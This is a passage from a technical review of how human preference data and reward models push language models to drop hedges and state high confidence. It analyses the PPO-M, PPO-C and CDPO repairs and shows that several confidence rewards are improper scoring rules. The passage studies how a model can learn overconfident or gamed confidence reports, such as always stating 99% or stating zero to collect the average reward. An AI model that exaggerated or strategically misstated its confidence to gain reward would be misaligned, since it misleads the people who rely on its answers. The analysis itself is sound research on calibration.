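| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 | 10% |

Strengtheners were slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones, so annotators showed no preference for bold wording. Hedges were also more common in rejected answers, by a somewhat larger margin. In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Whether these figures are relative differences or percentage points, annotators chose the more popular wording only about 52% to 55% of the time.

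Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty. Penalizing hedges therefore pushes a model towards plain statements rather than towards "I'm 100% certain". Sadi and colleagues found such plain statements in most of the wrong answers of current models. Readers still take a plain statement as a confident one (see the last column of the table), so removing hedges raises the confidence a model conveys, even if it never uses a strengthener.

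The reward model's scores show the same preference as the datasets, but a much stronger one. A plain statement scored 5.9 higher than a hedge, which means odds of about 360 to 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, whereas annotators chose almost evenly between such texts. One likely reason is that the test replies were only openings, such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, and the reward model had probably seen few replies like that in training. The scores are therefore better evidence for the order of the three kinds of wording than for the size of the gaps. They also can't show how the reward model treats a hedge on a wrong answer, because the replies contained no answers.

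### Hedged answers may be worse answers

Annotators who don't mind hedging could still reject hedged answers more often if those answers are more often wrong. When the nine models answered MMLU questions, 53% of their answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of those with hedges. Given one answer of each kind with those accuracies, a judge who ignored tone, picked the right answer when only one was right, and otherwise tossed a coin would choose the strengthened one about 60% of the time. That gap is larger than the one in the preference datasets. The datasets contain different tasks, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they show that a difference in quality could explain the whole effect.

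The counts also combine right and wrong answers, which must be separated to test whether a reward is proper. Annotators who follow the log score prefer a stated 90% to a stated 60% in 60% of comparisons when the answer is right and in 20% when it is wrong. If 85% of the answers are right, they pick the more confident version in 54% of all comparisons. Annotators who slightly dislike hedges regardless of the truth could produce the same 54%. A small overall preference for unhedged text therefore can't show whether annotators would give a model a strictly proper reward, as the first group would, or teach it never to hedge, as the second would.

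Evidence from the models themselves makes a harmful effect more likely. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from the GPT-3 family at successive stages of training. The base model and the version fine-tuned on examples produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version produced more strengtheners than hedges. LLaMA-2 chat models showed the same reversal relative to their base models, although they had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF. These results suggest that RLHF changed the wording, but they don't show that annotators' dislike of hedges caused the change, because the annotator preference counts come from datasets used to train a different reward model.

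### Assertive answers hide their errors

Tone can also affect whether a labeller notices a mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to vary the tone of summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five language models. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to get a more careful estimate of the errors.

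| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' reports reversed the actual order, with the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones. The error rate they reported was more than half the researchers' figure for cautious answers but only about a tenth of it for assertive ones. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have done so thoroughly.

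These figures are rough, because the 300 answers were split among five instructions, two of which varied the complexity of the language, leaving about 60 answers for each. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain their lower error rate. Neither point explains why the crowdworkers missed so many more errors in assertive text.

This is a more serious problem for a preference reward than a mild dislike of hedges. Under a proper scoring rule, the penalty for a wrong answer must grow with its stated confidence. Labellers who notice fewer errors as the tone becomes more assertive may penalise confident errors less than hesitant ones. The experiment suggests that the reward for wrong answers could rise with confidence, but it measured reported errors rather than choices between two versions of an answer, so it doesn't give the reward for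 each level of confidence.

Another group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers. Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, but the causation could run either way, since people may perceive better answers as more assertive. The assertive instruction raised quality ratings only slightly, while answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest ratings. This resembles the penalty on hedging in the preference datasets and has a similar confound, because the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. In a separate experiment, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other kind of error, and much more than factual errors did.

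Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive for its quality. The researchers consider this evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, but they call it preliminary because the models differed in many ways besides their use of preference data.

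### Preferences vary between datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues derived features from the preference data instead of starting with a list of phrases as *Relying on the Unreliable* did. For each of seven datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for the answer's length.

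| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes between chatbots) | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit (forum replies) | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
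| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses hedging and tentative language | +3 |
| Community Alignment (personal values) | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |

Most of these results show a penalty for hedging, and some of the effects are much larger than those Zhou and colleagues found. On contested topics such as abortion, however, PRISM annotators marked down answers that took a firm side, though they also disliked refusals to give any view. In PKU-SafeRLHF, tentative language seems to have done slightly better than assertive language, but the 3-point effect is too small to support much. Developers often mix several preference datasets, so a reward model may learn to penalize hedging more on some kinds of prompts than on others.

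Many of the features combine hedging with something else. An answer that "expresses uncertainty or deflects" may lose because it doesn't help, and "cautious, noncommittal framing" on LMArena includes disclaimers and hypotheticals. On HH-RLHF, the features captured only 30% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance, so they miss most of what predicts choices there. Movva and colleagues stress that the estimates are correlations, but add that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause anyone's choice. If hedged answers lose because they are unhelpful, a reward model may still learn to penalise the hedge. They warn that on HH-RLHF in particular, a policy could simply learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

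The study can't show whether the preferences fit a proper scoring rule, because it excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. A firm opinion on abortion, for example, has no accuracy rate to compare its confidence with. The study does show that labellers have habitual preferences about tone on questions where accuracy isn't at stake. A reward model that learned those preferences could apply them to factual questions too.

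### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied the confidence heuristic, the tendency to take a human adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. The findings conflict. Rude (2023), in slides for a talk on expertise and forecasting, lists papers from 2004, 2011 and 2012 as evidence that overly precise forecasts can make experts more credible. A longer list of papers suggests that experts who give a range of outcomes lose no credibility, and sometimes gain it.

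Much of the conflict disappears if we distinguish uncertain statements from unsure speakers. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events, such as the outcome of a game. Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range, a numerical probability, or a statement that one result was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked hearing a confident-sounding adviser add "probably".

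Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people follow such advice as well as approve of it. In all but one of their studies, participants were at least as likely to choose an adviser's estimate over their own when the adviser included a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) as when the adviser gave only the estimate.

These results offer some hope for preference training. The hedges in the preference datasets are largely the kind people dislike, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A model that wrote "there is a 70% chance that it's Nouakchott" might avoid much of the penalty. However, the studies mostly concern future events, which no adviser could know for certain. A listener may be less forgiving of doubt about the capital of Mauritania, because it suggests that the speaker hasn't learned the answer. And even if people don't dislike a stated 70%, a proper reward also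 needs them to clearly prefer it to 90% when the answer is wrong.

Emphasis can also backfire, depending on its form. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain” (2024)* states its finding in its title, and a similar effect might explain why annotators preferred plain statements to strengthened ones. In the capital-city test, however, 96% of participants would have relied on "I am certain it's" and 92% on "It is certain it's", a difference of one person out of 25, which gives this explanation little support.

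Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* describes experiments in which less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that certainty was justified. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, if they varied it more between predictions. This comes close to rewarding discrimination, but an annotator who compares two answers to a single prompt never sees that variation, so ordinary preference data doesn't reward it.

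### How people act on hedges

People who dislike a hedge may still make good use of it. In the capital-city test, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions, each with the opening words of a fictional AI agent's reply. Participants chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They saw no answers and were unlikely to know the capitals, so they had to decide almost entirely from the wording.

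People were more willing to rely on an answer when its phrasing was more confident. Only 4% would rely on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 44% for "I think it's", 64% for "I'm fairly certain it's" and 96% for "I'm 100% certain it's". They placed plain statements near the top of this scale. So if a model hedges some answers and states the rest plainly, readers will assume the model is nearly certain of the rest.

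How much people rely on an expression of confidence varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a similar task to bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair of languages. Participants relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied more on replies in Japanese than in English for every kind of marker, including hedges. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, in line with the norms of the language, but readers discounted those hedges. A reward that is proper for the English phrase "I think" could therefore be improper for a literal translation, because the two phrases convey different levels of confidence.

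Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often people would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer, by multiplying the rate at which people relied on strongly worded answers by the share of those answers that a model got wrong on MMLU. For GPT-4o the result was 7% in English and 12% in Japanese, while for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B it was 25% and 55%. High reliance isn't unreasonable in itself, since 89% of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right. But readers can't tell from the wording how reliable the model is, and 70% of Llama-3.1-8B's strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong.

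Whether hedges help people depends on where the hedges appear. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of GPT-4.1 choosing puzzle pieces from a human partner's descriptions. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. 210 people took the partner's role and decided whether to accept each move. Each person saw one version of the messages, usually without seeing the board.

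| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Description of the chosen piece added | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

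When the researchers placed hedges only on wrong moves, participants distinguished right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board. No deployed model could do this, because it required knowing which moves were wrong. In a more realistic version, the researchers added a hedge whenever the model's reported beliefs about the pieces were spread out enough. On these moves, that uncertainty was no better than chance at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5). Participants still acted on the hedges, and they distinguished right moves from wrong ones less well than people who saw the same descriptions without hedges.

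A reward that made models hedge more often, but no more appropriately, could therefore leave people worse off. Poelitz and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which people accepted replies beginning "I'm not sure" less often but made no more accurate decisions. In both experiments, people took even uninformative hedges seriously. Annotators who did the same could not quickly tell a justified hedge from an unjustified one without checking the answer.

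### After a confident mistake

People change their behaviour once they learn that a confident source was wrong. Zhou and colleagues turned the capital-city test into a 50-round game in which half of Marvin's answers were wrong. There were three groups, each with 25 new players. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for looking up the answer. They learned the result after each round.

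In the calibrated group, Marvin used strengtheners only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, and players made the best choice 97% of the time. In the overconfident group, Marvin attached a strengthener to five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the remaining 30. These players made the best choice in 76% of the first 20 rounds and only 86% of the later ones. In the third group, Marvin hedged five right answers early on. These players made the best choice in only 66% of the early rounds but 98% of the later ones.

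Players in the overconfident group accepted 73% of Marvin's confident wrong answers, which the researchers describe as relying too much on Marvin. But two thirds of Marvin's answers with strengtheners in those rounds were right, and relying on an answer gains points on average whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A player who always relied on answers with strengtheners and never on hedged ones would have chosen well in 15 of the first 20 rounds (75%), almost exactly the group's own rate.

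The avoidable mistakes came later, when the same simple policy would have been right every time. Players in this group relied on 9% of hedged answers, which accounts for only about a third of their later mistakes. To make the rest, they must have rejected about a fifth of the confident answers, all of which were now right. Five confident errors had reduced their trust in Marvin, and 30 rounds without another did not fully restore it. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of players, so the exact figures are uncertain.

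A proper reward needs this habit, because it penalises unjustified confidence more than early underconfidence. The players who showed it learned the truth after every answer. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin likewise found that a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. Annotators usually compare two answers without learning which was right, so their choices can penalise a confident error only if they know about the error before choosing. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most errors, even with instructions to look things up.

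## Reward models that favour high stated confidence, and attempts to repair them

Few preference datasets contain answers that end with a confidence score, so they give almost no direct evidence of whether people prefer "Confidence: 9" to "Confidence: 2". A reward model trained on such data will still score the two versions differently, and a policy trained against it will learn from the difference. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference and tried two ways to correct it.

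### The same answer with a different number

The test uses RewardBench, which has nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Leng and colleagues put an instruction before each prompt saying that the answer should end with a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then added random scores to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. The table gives the counts for three reward models. ArmoRM and Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture are ordinary reward models, while Tulu 2 DPO is a language model trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward for each answer.

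| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores: rejected answer wins | 231 of 2,968 | 514 of 2,974 | 745 of 2,985 |
| Rejected answer scored high, chosen answer scored low: rejected answer wins | 1,754 of 2,952 | 1,542 of 2,982 | 1,063 of 2,985 |
| Same chosen answer twice: high score wins | 2,884 of 2,973 | 2,908 of 2,984 | 1,780 of 2,985 |
| Same rejected answer twice: high score wins | 2,598 of 2,972 | 2,785 of 2,962 | 1,755 of 2,977 |

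ArmoRM ranked the rejected answer above the chosen one in 8% of pairs when the answers had no confidence scores. This rose to 59% when the rejected answer had a high confidence score and the chosen answer had a low one.

The last row matters most for a scoring rule, because under any strictly proper rule the reward for a wrong answer must fall as its stated confidence rises. ArmoRM gave the confident version a higher reward for 87% of the rejected answers, and Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture did so for 94%. With either model, a policy would usually get a higher reward by stating high confidence, whether or not its answer was right.

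However, a rejected answer isn't always wrong. For a RewardBench prompt about how to detail a car, the rejected answer is a reasonable description of washing, polishing and vacuuming. The requested number is confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness", so for prompts like this there is no event whose probability it could match. The counts also record only which version scored higher, not by how much, so they don't measure the size of the incentive to exaggerate.

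Leng and colleagues repeated the test on 15 reward models in all, and every one favoured high confidence scores on both chosen and rejected answers. On chosen answers, the models favoured the high-confidence version between 56% (UltraRM) and 97% (Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture) of the time. Most favoured it slightly less often on rejected answers, so answer quality had some effect.

The instruction to give a confidence score caused part of the effect. When the researchers removed it and left only the appended number, ArmoRM favoured the high score on 53% of rejected answers, down from 87%. StableLM 2 12B then favoured the low score on about 60% of both chosen and rejected answers. Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture still favoured the high score on 87% of rejected answers. Asking for a confidence score is the normal way to get one, so the results with the instruction are closer to what happens in training.

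### Retests in 2026

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests words instead of numbers, comparing the rewards for answers with and without an expression of uncertainty at the front. Every reward model in the study significantly favoured direct wrong answers. When the right answer carried the uncertain wording, the models' accuracy at identifying it dropped by 22.6% on average. The bias that Leng and colleagues found therefore also affects hedged wording, as the scores for "I think it's" in the previous section suggested.

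The paper calls a reward model unbiased if it scores a direct right answer at least as high as a hedged right answer, and ranks a hedged wrong answer third and a direct wrong answer last. The paper's correction moved all the tested models towards this order. Each corrected model favoured direct wording where it had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where it had ranked them wrongly.

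A proper reward must produce this order, but the linear rule, which is not proper, produces it too. The gap in reward between the two wrong answers must also be the right size relative to the gap between the two right ones. Otherwise, a reward model could follow the recommended order and still make a direct statement the best choice for an answer that is 51% likely to be right.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure to others. It notes that models can write longer answers when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate more. A penalty on long answers could therefore also discourage expressions of doubt.

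### How the bias reaches the trained model

Leng and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models state higher confidence by comparing two models with their versions from before preference training. They used a Llama 3 8B model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the last step of RLHF, and Tulu 2 7B, trained with DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, the models' stated confidence was spread over a range of values before preference training and concentrated at the top of the scale afterwards. The same pattern appeared on five other datasets.

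The researchers then ran PPO themselves, starting from versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had been fine-tuned on examples. The table gives the ECE, with accuracy in brackets, for Llama 3 8B when it reasoned before answering. "PPO with scores" is ordinary PPO in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts ask for a confidence score. The two repairs, PPO-M and PPO-C, use the same prompts.

| Dataset | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with scores | PPO-M | PPO-C |
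|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.44 (55%) | 0.26 (74%) | 0.26 (74%) | 0.19 (77%) | 0.15 (76%) |
| SciQ (science) | 0.09 (86%) | 0.09 (88%) | 0.13 (87%) | 0.04 (88%) | 0.02 (87%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.19 (71%) | 0.18 (74%) | 0.27 (72%) | 0.16 (73%) | 0.12 (72%) |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.44 (42%) | 0.47 (41%) | 0.55 (41%) | 0.43 (44%) | 0.33 (47%) |
| Object counting | 0.45 (54%) | 0.37 (63%) | 0.34 (66%) | 0.29 (70%) | 0.25 (70%) |
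| Professional exams | 0.46 (42%) | 0.43 (46%) | 0.55 (43%) | 0.43 (44%) | 0.38 (44%) |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. Across two models and six datasets, with and without reasoning, ECE rose in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13. Llama's ECE mostly fell, largely because its accuracy improved while its confidence was already very high. Ordinary PPO is also a weak test of the reward model's bias, because none of its training prompts asked for a confidence score.

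PPO with scores is a better test because the biased reward model scores the numbers the policy writes. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. (If it is underconfident at some levels, the sum is too high.) Averaged over the six datasets, with and without reasoning, Llama's estimated confidence is about 94% before PPO, 95% after ordinary PPO and 99% after PPO with scores. On object counting, ECE and accuracy add up to exactly 100% and the AUROC is 0.50, which is what a model would get by stating 10 out of 10 for every answer.

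Mistral changed much less. Its ECE was higher after PPO with scores than after ordinary PPO in only 6 of 12 comparisons. Mistral was trained with a fifth of Llama's learning rate and an initial KL penalty five times as strong, so it probably had less opportunity to learn the bias.

### PPO-M trains the reward model on confidence scores

PPO-M changes the reward model before PPO begins. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 pairs from each of 12 preference datasets. Where the data included quality ratings, they kept only pairs with a clear difference, because two mathematical solutions ranked differently may reach the same correct result. They made a high-scored and a low-scored copy of every answer, again with random numbers from 7 to 10 and from 0 to 3. They then trained the reward model R further with the loss

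−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The first term falls as the reward model favours high scores on chosen answers, and the second falls as it favours low scores on rejected ones.

To find the best report under this reward, take a single answer, and let b be the probability, given everything the reward model can detect, that an answer like this is of the chosen kind. Let D be the answer's reward with a high score minus its reward with a low score. The average loss is then

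−b·ln σ(D) − (1 − b)·ln(1 − σ(D)).

This is the negative of the log score for a forecast of σ(D), so it is smallest when σ(D) = b, which means

D = ln(b / (1 − b)).

The gap between the two rewards is thus the log-odds that the answer is of the chosen kind. The reward for the high score is 2.2 more than for the low one at b = 90%, 0.4 more at 60%, and 0.4 less at 40%. A policy maximising this reward states high confidence whenever b is above one half and low confidence whenever it is below. The reward model's loss is strictly proper for b, but the reward that the model gives the policy is not proper, because the best report is the same at b = 60% as at b = 99%.

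Another problem is that the researchers assigned confidence scores of 7 or 10 at random, regardless of the answer's quality, so a reward model that fits the data perfectly gives both the same reward. A policy therefore can't learn from this loss when to say 7 and when to say 10. The training data also contains no scores from 4 to 6, which an honest model would need for its most doubtful answers.

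The policy has no access to b, so it responds to the average gap over answers it can't tell apart. Suppose the reward model gives right answers b = 90% and wrong ones b = 10%. An answer with chance p of being right then gets, on average, 2.2 × (2p − 1) more reward with a high confidence score than with a low one. High confidence is therefore best when p is above 50%, as under the linear rule. If the reward model recognises right answers better than wrong ones, the threshold falls. With b = 90% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones, high confidence is best whenever p is above 16%.

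The KL penalty offers little protection at the strength used here. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of a high score over a low one by (b / (1 − b))^(1/β). Llama's training started with β = 0.01, so for b = 60% this factor is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. A policy that reached this optimum would almost never state a low score for such an answer.

In practice, the repaired reward model was much less decisive than the formula allows. It favoured the high confidence score on 64% of chosen answers, down from 97%, and on 38% of rejected ones, down from 94%. The repair removed most of the blanket preference for high scores, and the model still ranked the right answer first in 82% of the original pairs, almost the same as before. However, it rewarded the wrong level of confidence for more than a third of the answers.

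A developer could instead use σ(D), the same reward model's estimate of b, to give the policy a reward of −(s − σ(D))², where s is the policy's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy would then maximise its expected reward by reporting its expectation of σ(D). If the reward model's estimates are calibrated, that expectation equals the chance that the answer is of the chosen kind. Leng and colleagues didn't try this.

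### PPO-C adjusts the reward during training

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it. When a policy states a confidence score, the training code removes the score from the answer and gives the rest to the reward model, which returns a reward r̂. The policy then receives

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

Here, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, w is a weight set to 2, and Δ is a running average of past rewards. Higher stated confidence increases the reward for an answer that scores above this average and reduces it for one that scores below.

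For a given answer, the reward changes by w(r̂ − Δ) for each unit of s. This slope doesn't depend on s, so the best report is 1 if the answer's expected score is above the average and 0 if it isn't. No intermediate report is the unique best choice. In the first version of PPO-C, released by Leng and colleagues in October 2024, the added term was w·|r̂|·(s − 0.5), with a plus sign for answers above the average and a minus sign for the others. This term is also linear in s, so it has the same fault.

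The threshold for full confidence depends on how good the policy's other answers are. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 70% of all answers are right, so Δ is 0.7. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, expected reward is then highest at full confidence, and for one with a 60% chance, it is highest at zero confidence. If overall accuracy rose to 90%, zero confidence would also be best for the 80% answer. Under a strictly proper rule, stating 80% for that answer would give the highest expected reward in both cases.

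The Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so a real reward model may score answers to one prompt higher overall than answers to another. PPO-C compares every reward with a single average over many prompts, so a wrong answer may get a higher reward when stated with high confidence just because answers to its prompt tend to score high.

With w = 2, an answer at full confidence earns 2r̂ − Δ, while an answer at zero confidence earns Δ regardless of its quality. A policy whose expected reward is below average can therefore earn the average by stating zero confidence, and it then has no incentive to improve the answer.

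### Why calibration improved anyway

Of the two repairs, PPO-C gave a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons and PPO-M in 23. The exception was a tiny increase on Llama's professional exams. Averaged over the six datasets with and without reasoning, Llama's ECE was 0.35 after ordinary PPO, 0.32 after PPO-M and 0.27 after PPO-C. Mistral's averages were 0.37, 0.30 and 0.32 respectively, so PPO-M did slightly better than PPO-C on that model. Accuracy changed little under either repair, as did scores on two benchmarks of conversational and technical prompts.

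Some of the individual results behind these averages are very poor. When the models had to answer GSM8K's arithmetic problems without showing any reasoning, they got only about 10% right. Under both repairs, they still stated confidence of around 90% or more, and their ECE stayed at about 0.80 or above.

An improper reward can improve calibration if the model starts out confident about everything. Suppose half of a model's answers have an 80% chance of being right, the other half have a 30% chance, and its stated confidence is 95% for all of them. Its ECE is 0.40. Either repair would push stated confidence towards 100% for the first group and towards zero for the second. Along the way, stated confidence might be 90% and 40%, which gives an ECE of 0.10. If training continued to the optimum, ECE would rise to 0.25, still below the initial 0.40.

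Training in the experiment stopped long before the models reached the optimum. It made one pass over 20,480 prompts, fewer than a quarter of which asked for a confidence score. Adding ECE and accuracy as before gives Llama an average confidence of about 92% after PPO-M and at most 87% after PPO-C, while its average accuracy was about 60%. With a gap that large, almost any reward that lowered confidence would have reduced ECE.

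AUROC should also have risen if the models had learned which answers deserved less confidence. It was higher than under ordinary PPO in only 13 of 24 comparisons for PPO-M and 16 of 24 for PPO-C, although Leng and colleagues say that it rose consistently. With either repair, it remained between 0.49 and 0.70. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from lower confidence overall rather than better separation of right and wrong answers.

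An experiment with the weight w in PPO-C supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Llama with w at 0.5, 1 and 2, and tested it without reasoning. As w increased, average ECE over the six datasets fell from 0.41 to 0.37 to 0.33, while average AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.54. On SciQ, where Llama was right about 90% of the time, ECE dropped from 0.070 to 0.009 and then rose to 0.032. That rise could be noise, or confidence could have fallen below accuracy. A larger weight on the linear term acts like a weaker KL penalty, pushing reports further towards the ends of the scale.

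Combining the two repairs generally gave worse results than using either alone. The combination makes little use of PPO-M, because PPO-C removes the confidence score before the reward model evaluates the answer.

### CDPO and better discrimination

The same idea works without a separate reward model. Calibrated DPO (CDPO) adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the ordinary DPO loss, using the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. Leng and colleagues applied it to models that had already been through DPO. These are the results for Mistral 7B when it reasoned before answering:

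| Dataset | DPO: ECE | CDPO: ECE | DPO: accuracy | CDPO: accuracy | DPO: AUROC | CDPO: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.19 | 57% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SciQ | 0.09 | 0.06 | 90% | 88% | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.18 | 0.07 | 76% | 76% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.33 | 0.18 | 60% | 62% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Object counting | 0.46 | 0.32 | 54% | 55% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Professional exams | 0.50 | 0.29 | 46% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.61 |

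Some of this improvement came from the extra training data. Continuing ordinary DPO on the same pairs without confidence scores reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.35 on GSM8K and to 0.02 on SciQ, which was lower than CDPO's result. CDPO had the lower ECE on the other five datasets.

Unlike the two PPO repairs, CDPO also made confidence more informative. AUROC was higher than with ordinary DPO in all 24 comparisons, across both models and both ways of answering. This is the study's best evidence that preference data can train a model to state lower confidence in answers that are more likely to be wrong.

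CDPO nevertheless has the same optimum as PPO-M, where the implied reward gap is ln(b / (1 − b)). With the experiment's β of 0.01, this gap again multiplies the policy's odds of a high score over a low one by (b / (1 − b))^100. The good results may depend on stopping early. At the start of training, when the gap is close to zero, each step changes it roughly in proportion to b − 0.5. An answer with b = 90% therefore gets four times the upward push of one with b = 60%, and an answer with b = 20% gets a downward push. Stopping at this stage would leave confidence graded by quality instead of pushed to one of two extremes, as it would be if training ran to the end. Leng and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data and didn't report what happens with longer training.

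### Linear terms in other confidence rewards

Rewards proportional to stated confidence also appear in work unrelated to preference data. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check whether a source document supports a claim. The model gives a label, evidence, reasoning and a confidence γ between 0 and 1. Most of its reward depends on the format, evidence and reasoning, but a "calibration" term adds 0.15γ if the label is right and deducts 0.10γ if it is wrong.

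If the label has a chance p of being right, the expected value of this term is

0.15γp − 0.10γ(1 − p) = γ(0.25p − 0.10).

The expression in brackets is positive whenever p is above 40%, so full confidence maximises the expected reward for any label with more than a 40% chance of being right. With only two labels to choose from, the likelier one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a model that picks it should always state full confidence. Yuan and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on overconfident errors, but it never makes a lower confidence the best report for such a model.

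Making the penalty larger than the bonus would move the threshold, but the best report would still be either full or zero confidence. If a correct answer earned 0.10γ and a wrong one lost 0.15γ, where γ is the stated confidence, full confidence would be best when the probability of being correct, p, is above 60%, and zero confidence would be best below that. Deducting the squared difference between γ and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) instead, as the Brier score does, would make γ = p the best report.

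In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further and call a linear rule strictly proper. In their method, the model plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions, stating a confidence and receiving a score each time. A record of the game then goes into the prompt for later questions, and the model's weights aren't trained. The main version uses a form of the log score, and they correctly prove that honest reports score highest under it.

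They also tested a symmetric version, which pays c − 1/k for a right answer and −(c − 1/k) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence and k is the number of options. They write that symmetric rules "are still strictly proper", and later that this one "keeps strict properness". If the answer has a chance p of being right, however, the expected score is

p(c − 1/k) − (1 − p)(c − 1/k) = (2p − 1)(c − 1/k),

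which is a straight line in c. With four options, the game allows reports from 25% to 99%. A player with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.07 for saying 60% and 0.15 for saying 99%. A player with a 40% chance does best by saying 25%. The proof in the paper covers only the log score.

The mistake had little effect on the results. The log score did better on 11 of 16 measures, but the average difference in ECE was only 0.011. The method does not train the model to maximise its game score, so the incentive to exaggerate does not directly affect the model. The record in the prompt also lists the model's average confidence and accuracy and labels the model overconfident or underconfident where appropriate, which is useful feedback under any scoring rule.

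Fang and colleagues conclude that others can use whichever proper rule is easier to implement. That advice is sound for proper rules, but the paper's symmetric rule is not proper. A developer who used it as a reward in reinforcement learning would train the model to state 99% confidence whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong.

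## Preferences taken from a listener who is checked against the truth

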